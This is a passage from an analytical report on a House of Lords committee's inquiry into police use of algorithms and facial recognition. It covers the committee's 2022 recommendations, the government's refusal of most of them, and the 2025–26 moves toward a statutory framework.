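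New Zealand also acquired its algorithms differently. A 2018 government survey found that departments had built many of them themselves, often with outside experts, and that suppliers usually made their products to order. Gavaghan thought this gave the government more control. He contrasted it with a 2020 police trial of facial recognition, which went ahead without proper authorisation and soon collapsed because the software was poor at recognising Māori and Pacific faces. To improve it, the police would have needed many more photographs of Māori and Pacific people, perhaps from passport or driving licence records, but people had not provided their photographs for that purpose.

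The witnesses disagreed less about commercial secrecy than they seemed to. Yeung objected to public bodies using suppliers' intellectual property as a reason not to disclose information, but she was content for independent experts to examine the data and the model in confidence. Lewis proposed much the same, pointing out that the police already let vetted outsiders scrutinise covert tactics. Owens was willing to explain how his software worked, but not in enough detail for a competitor to copy it. In practice, secrecy went much further than any of them defended. Hamwee told Malthouse that the committee had not managed to see any contracts.

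Several peers wondered whether a central body should approve products. Yeung mentioned the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses medicines for the health service, though she had not thought the comparison through. Malthouse said that the government already certified mature equipment such as speed cameras, but that the police had to be free to try new things and sometimes fail. He conceded that some forces had bought badly, citing Greater Manchester's troubled computer system. Lewis wanted more central purchasing but thought a policing body should run it, because the Home Office would be spending the forces' money without answering to them.

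### Common principles or local accountability

Primarolo asked the police witnesses who was accountable if a tool was biased or someone misused it. They named the chief constable, who answered to voters through the police and crime commissioner. Preston added that a person whose rights the police had infringed could use the complaints system and ultimately go to court. Primarolo doubted that 43 separate structures could work clearly. Michael said he would worry more about central direction, and that her concern made sense only if she wanted a centrally controlled police force. She replied that she wanted principles on accountability.

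Michael explained whom local people could blame, but Primarolo wanted to know whether someone in one county had the same protection as someone in the next. Local elections cannot settle Primarolo's question. They are also an imprecise way to assign blame, because voters choose a commissioner for many reasons and may not know that their force has the tool. Lewis, who had retired and stressed that he was speaking personally, thought co-ordination had become worse since commissioners took control of forces' budgets.

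Malthouse sided with Michael. Shackleton told him that the committee had found at least 30 bodies with a role in governing police data and technology. Malthouse accepted that the system was complicated but said that the law gave it consistency, and that anyone with a complaint about misused data could go to the ICO. The ICO wrote that it enforced data protection and freedom of information law, among other legislation. But another regulator is mainly responsible for the Equality Act, which matters a great deal when a tool is biased. Delacroix had also said that everybody knew the ICO was rather stretched.

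National guidance often came late. Ricketts was uneasy that the College of Policing had acted on live facial recognition only after the Court of Appeal had found fault with its use, by which time the police had already infringed someone's rights. Tucker agreed this was a fair point but said it was hard to write guidance for a technology that was still developing. Local ethics committees could act sooner, and Van Brakel thought the one in the West Midlands might be a model for other countries. Yeung called such committees a good start but wanted them to have a legal basis, because otherwise a force could disregard their advice.

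### A ban, a moratorium, a statute or guidance

| Option | Main supporters | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Carlo, Liberty | No live facial recognition by the police in public places |
| Moratorium | Carlo | No use of newer forms of retrospective facial recognition until safeguards exist |
| General statute | Yeung, Wachter | Enforceable rules, stricter where the risk to people is greater |
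| Existing law with guidance | Malthouse, Tucker | Current human rights, equality, data protection and police powers law, with guidance as each tool matures |

Liberty argued that regulation could not make live facial recognition acceptable, because scanning everyone who walked past was itself the harm. It cited a survey in which 40% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from an event where police were using it. People do not always act as they say they will, but the figure suggests that the cameras could discourage lawful protest. Shackleton asked Carlo whether it would help if officers had to apply to a judge before acting on a match. Carlo said this would be a completely different system, since officers have to respond to a live alert while the person is still nearby. Ricketts was uncomfortable with outright bans because of exceptional cases such as terrorism, although Carlo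 had said that her proposal did not cover national security.

A moratorium would leave the final decision open. Primarolo compared the situation to the early debate on embryo research, when scientists could do far more than the public understood or accepted. McCartney favoured acting early, because a technology became very hard to withdraw once the police could say it had caught a murderer. Malthouse was nervous about a pause until certification, which he thought would bring him requests for permission every day. A rule covering only tools that could lead to a stop, an arrest or a longer time in prison would produce far fewer requests than one covering all police software.

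The choice between a statute and guidance was more finely balanced. Yeung and Malthouse both thought the law's existing principles were sound. Malthouse concluded that Parliament could largely rely on them, because technology changed too quickly for a new law each time. Yeung thought the principles were no use to front-line staff until someone had turned them into specific safeguards, and that Parliament should do so. She did not want a separate law for every tool, which answers much of Malthouse's objection. Raab also preferred to regulate what the police were trying to do rather than each technology, though he warned that general law was difficult to translate into instructions for an officer on the beat.

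Wachter gave another reason to doubt that existing law was enough. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, but a program can draw conclusions about someone from how similar people behave, without knowing who that person is. Liberty gave the example of GPS tags, which the Home Office had begun to fit to some people on immigration bail. Home Office policy let officials look at the wearers' location records if these might be relevant to a claim about private or family life. In criminal justice, the authorities could use data from electronic tags only for specified purposes. Much the same technology therefore had weaker safeguards in immigration than in criminal justice, and Liberty said that Parliament had never debated the change.

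In a joint written submission, the Police Digital Service and the national bodies for chief constables and commissioners asked for legislation to provide "a clearer basis on which to make policies and decisions about deployment". But when Hamwee asked Michael, vice-chair of the commissioners' association, to explain the request, he said the law should establish values and leave out detailed rules. She then asked whether the country needed more legislation or should rely on existing law and court decisions. He appeared to favour the latter and said well-intentioned laws often got in the way.

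The two positions are compatible if the police bodies wanted a short statement of principles, but such a statement would not have given them much of the clarity they had asked for. A chief constable who wants to know who may be included on a watchlist needs a rule, or at least detailed guidance, and Liberty argued that the College's draft guidance repeated many of the faults that the Court of Appeal had identified. The question was still open in February 2026, when the government was consulting on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO welcomed the aim of greater clarity but said that data protection law had to remain central.

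## The committee's report, the government's reply and the position in 2026

The committee sided with the academics and campaigners on most of these disputes. In *Technology rules?* (HL Paper 180), published on 30 March 2022, it called for enforceable duties where the minister had preferred to trust chief constables. But it left the choice of tools to the 43 forces and did not ask for a ban on live facial recognition.

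Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI in justice system* reports that the committee's members had uncovered "a new Wild West", in which technologies were developing faster than public awareness, government and legislation. Police forces could commission or buy any tool they liked, often from companies that cited confidentiality when asked how their products worked. No tool had to meet a minimum scientific or ethical standard. Computer Weekly's *Overhaul of UK police tech needed to prevent abuse* quotes the committee's view that users were "in effect making it up as they go along".

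The committee wrote that harm and distrust might outweigh the benefits if nobody dealt with the risks. Computing's *Government rejects Lords proposals on police facial recognition* later overstated this, reporting that the committee thought the harms were likely to outweigh the benefits.

### What the committee recommended

The central proposal was a single national body, independent of government, with its own budget and a statutory basis. SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022) describes how it would work. The body would set minimum scientific standards, which ministers would turn into regulations, and would then test each tool against them. Police forces could deploy only certified tools, and after a transition period this would also apply to tools already in use. Forces could buy any certified product. Hamwee compared the certificate to the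 BSI kitemark, which shows that a product meets an agreed standard, and added that the police would still have to judge whether each deployment was necessary and proportionate.

This would have relieved forces of testing that, according to Taylor's evidence, they could not afford, but it was also very ambitious. As SCL summarises it, the rule has no exemption for low-risk tools, so the new body might have faced a long queue, much as Malthouse had feared.

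The committee wanted to base the register on the government's algorithmic transparency standard. It proposed making the standard compulsory for all advanced algorithms that were used to apply the law and affected individuals, directly or indirectly. Anyone would be able to look up where a tool was in use and whether it had a certificate, and public bodies that failed to complete their entries would face penalties.

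An Act of Parliament would set out general principles, including transparency, and regulations would supply the detail. Ministers can change regulations without a new Act, which partly answers the objection that technology moves too fast for legislation.

The committee wanted mandatory training for officers and officials who used advanced tools, and for people who administered justice. Inspectors would check that users had the right training and that institutions allowed people to challenge a result. Suppliers would have to design tools that provided an explanation for each result and showed how certain it was. The committee also wanted a public impact assessment, covering bias and wider social effects, each time a public body used a tool in a new context or for a new purpose.

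Sources differ on how strong two other recommendations were. Computer Weekly reported that the committee wanted local or regional ethics committees, on a statutory basis, to examine whether each use was legitimate, necessary and proportionate. According to SCL's summary, the committee recommended only that the Home Office encourage and facilitate such bodies. The committee's press notice, *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022), called for a duty of candour on the police, an obligation to be open about what they use and what goes wrong. In the later debate, Hamwee said the committee had asked ministers to consider what level of candour was appropriate, which left them to design the duty.

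### No ban on live facial recognition

The committee asked the government to say under what conditions it would be willing to impose a moratorium on a technology, and wanted the national body to be able to refuse certificates under those conditions. It did not recommend a moratorium itself, or the ban that Carlo and Liberty had wanted.

Retrospective certification could have led to the cameras being removed from the streets if the software had failed the tests. It would not have satisfied Liberty, which objected to the scanning itself. The cross-party committee agreed the report unanimously, and it seems unlikely that its members could have agreed on an outright ban, given Ricketts's discomfort with such bans.

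### The government's reply

The UK government published its *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* on 23 June 2022. Ministers said "a comprehensive network of checks and balances" already existed, according to Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations*. The table combines that account with what peers told the House about the response, as transcribed by Parallel Parliament.

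| Recommendation | Reply | Reason or undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| National body and certification | Refused | Certificates could create false confidence and cost too much |
| Power to impose moratoriums | Refused | They used up resources and could delay new equipment |
| New primary legislation | Refused | Existing law already required safe and ethical use |
| Compulsory register, statutory transparency, duty of candour | Refused | A legal duty of transparency might limit police openness to whatever the statute listed |
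| Mandatory training | Refused | Training was a matter for the College of Policing and the Judicial College |
| Statutory ethics committees | Refused | Only MPs and elected commissioners could act for the public, though ministers would support local feedback |
| National guidance on accountability | Refused | Police and crime commissioners held forces to account |
| Simpler oversight | Accepted in part | Ministers would consolidate structures where this was likely to help |
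| Research on predictive algorithms | Accepted in broad terms | Ministers would work with the justice system on long-term evaluation |

Some of these reasons are weak. A transparency law sets a minimum, and a force could still publish more. The two colleges did run training, but the committee was asking for new duties, which Parliament can impose on any public body.

The objection to certification is stronger. Hamwee herself reported that a speaker at a workshop on the report had raised thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The lesson was that a supplier can use a pass in a poor official test as a defence. However, this is a reason to make the test good rather than leave testing to 43 police forces.

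Ministers also pointed out that fingerprints and DNA had once been controversial and were now widely accepted. That comparison arguably supports the committee's case, because Parliament had passed specific laws on how long the police could keep both.

Hamwee wrote to Priti Patel, the Home Secretary, on 6 July. She said the committee was "disheartened" and thought the government was more satisfied with the current position than the evidence justified. She hoped the minister would explore the points in more depth when the House debated the report, rather than just repeat the formal response.

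### The debate of November 2022

The debate took place on 28 November in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and does not hold votes. Ten peers spoke besides the minister, Lord Sharpe, and none of them defended the government's reply. The critics included two Conservatives from the committee. One of them, Lord Hunt, said that police and crime commissioners lacked the expertise to oversee fast-moving technology and, given the turnout at some of their elections, also lacked the authority. His argument undercut the government's main reason for refusing national guidance.

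Baroness Sanderson addressed the government's favourite example, the Child Abuse Image Database. She had worked at the Home Office when it was introduced and agreed that it had transformed investigations, allowing officers to review a case with 10,000 images in an hour instead of up to three days. But the Home Office had helped to develop the system, piloted it and then extended it to every force. She thought it misleading to present this as normal when forces usually bought their own tools in a market that was "opaque at best and the Wild West at worst".

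Lord Hope, a retired senior judge, described a case that bears on Malthouse's suggestion that defendants could test the technology in court. A jury had convicted a man on the basis of an early form of facial recognition. Problems with legal aid had left him without an expert to challenge it, so Hope's court set the conviction aside, but a second jury also convicted him. The technology may well have been right, but the first trial was still unfair, and correcting that took an appeal and a retrial.

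Lord Paddick raised the problem of bias in the choice of which crimes to forecast. He said police used software to predict common crimes in poor neighbourhoods but not to direct resources towards high-value fraud. That choice could concentrate policing on poor people and ethnic minorities even if every forecast were correct, so testing the software's accuracy would not reveal the bias.

Chakrabarti wanted an equivalent of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which set out police powers in one place after the Brixton riots exposed a collapse of trust in the police. She argued that this time Parliament should act before a scandal. Lord Clement-Jones went further than the committee and asked for a moratorium on live facial recognition.

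Sharpe said that the government largely agreed with the committee about the challenges but was "not presently persuaded" by its overall recommendations. He called transparency "not optional" but would not mandate rules on it. He feared that bad actors would learn to game a certification scheme and that forces would hide behind the certificates. He offered more on training. New College of Policing guidance on live facial recognition required chief officers to train staff who used it in the system's capabilities and in how to respond to alerts, but the guidance covered no other technology.

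Sharpe said yes when asked whether the technology worked. He said that South Wales Police was making about 100 identifications a month with retrospective facial recognition, that trials of the live version had led to 70 arrests, and that there had been no reported thefts at rock concerts where police used the cameras. He did not say how many identifications were wrong or how many thefts usually occurred at such concerts, so these figures do little to resolve the committee's complaint about the lack of evaluation.

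Primarolo had asked him to bring the 43 forces together to share their experience and to appoint an expert panel, but he did not directly take up either request. Hamwee concluded that the government agreed with the committee about the problems but not about the solutions. The House agreed the motion, which only took note of the report and required no action.

Lord Ponsonby, speaking for the Labour opposition, had said that he agreed with all the recommendations "wholeheartedly". Labour took office in July 2024.

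### From refusal to a proposed law

The committee returned to the subject with a short inquiry into live facial recognition, which its chair described in a committee transcript as a follow-up to the earlier work. Computer Weekly reported that the committee told the Home Secretary in January 2024 that deployments had no clear legal basis, and asked for legislation specifically on facial recognition. This request was narrower than the general statute it had sought in 2022.

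Sharpe had called the regulatory model "proportionate and mature", but by March 2026 the Home Office took a different view. In a published letter, a parliamentary committee quoted a Labour minister describing the law on facial recognition as "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand", and asked when new legislation would arrive.

The Home Office ran its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 and promised a response within 12 weeks. Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that in July Lord Foster, by then chair of the Lords committee, asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, "Would you just explain why it's all taking so long?" The response came on 4 November, almost 38 weeks after the consultation closed.

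In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government said it intended to introduce a statutory framework for the police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), issued the same day, added that:

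- the law would allow police to use facial recognition only where this was proportionate and based on intelligence, when officers believed that wanted people could be in the area;
- any technology the police used would need rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender or race;
- the government would write a legal code of practice for the police, in consultation with the new regulator, and a separate code for businesses.

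None of this was yet law. The government planned to put the framework in a Police Reform Bill covering England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November.

The Home Office presented the changes as the result of its consultation, so their resemblance to the 2022 recommendations does not show that the Lords inquiry caused them. It also said that the public supported specific legislation. The consultation received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the department said were not representative. A survey of 3,920 adults, chosen to represent England and Wales, is a better guide to public opinion.

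Meanwhile the police were using live facial recognition more. The government had spent £11 million to triple the number of vans equipped with it. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The Home Office gave no figure for a similar area without cameras, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

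### How far the proposals meet the 2022 recommendations

The proposed watchdog comes closest to what the committee asked for, but it would have less power over new tools. The national body the committee proposed could have blocked a tool by withholding a certificate. The watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against a force. Unless the bill adds an approval system, a force could start using a tool and the watchdog would then have to prove that something was wrong.

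The framework is also narrower, covering biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", though Parliament could add others later. Programs that score people from their records, such as HART, OxRec and the prison categorisation tool, seem to fall outside it, although they made up much of what the committee examined.

There is little sign of a compulsory register. In 2024 the government required central departments to follow the transparency standard, but it did not extend this requirement to police forces. The November 2026 announcement does not mention a public register, so forces can apparently still choose whether to publish records of their algorithms. It also does not mention mandatory training, statutory ethics committees or a duty of candour.

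The government's white paper on police reform proposes national procurement of technology through a new National Police Service, which goes further than the national testing and local purchasing the committee wanted. In November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028. Ministers had cited these commissioners in 2022 as a reason to refuse both statutory ethics committees and national guidance on accountability.

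In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. He had watched recent deployments and seen that practice differed between forces. But he asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular technology worked, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. These gaps matter because a statute that merely required proportionate use could leave officers much of the discretion that the Court of Appeal had criticised.

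The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had asked for much more in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The joint committee had heard about face scanning in public places and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities. A general AI law could cover prison tools that the Home Office framework appears to leave out. The joint committee also wanted to stop large developers from passing liability to the organisations that used their systems, whereas Sharpe had placed responsibility firmly on the police. The joint committee's specialist adviser was Karen Yeung, one of the strongest critics of police trials at the Lords hearings, which may help to explain why some of the arguments are familiar. But it also took its own evidence,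 including more than 70 written submissions.

On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened another inquiry. *New inquiry* (2026) invites written evidence by 3 February 2027 on whether police technology delivers its intended benefits, what safeguards it needs and whether national procurement will help. The MPs have reason to be cautious about large national projects, since the police abandoned an attempt to modernise the Police National Database after it failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality. They also ask how forces are adopting AI, which is similar to what Hamwee asked the first three witnesses in June 2021.
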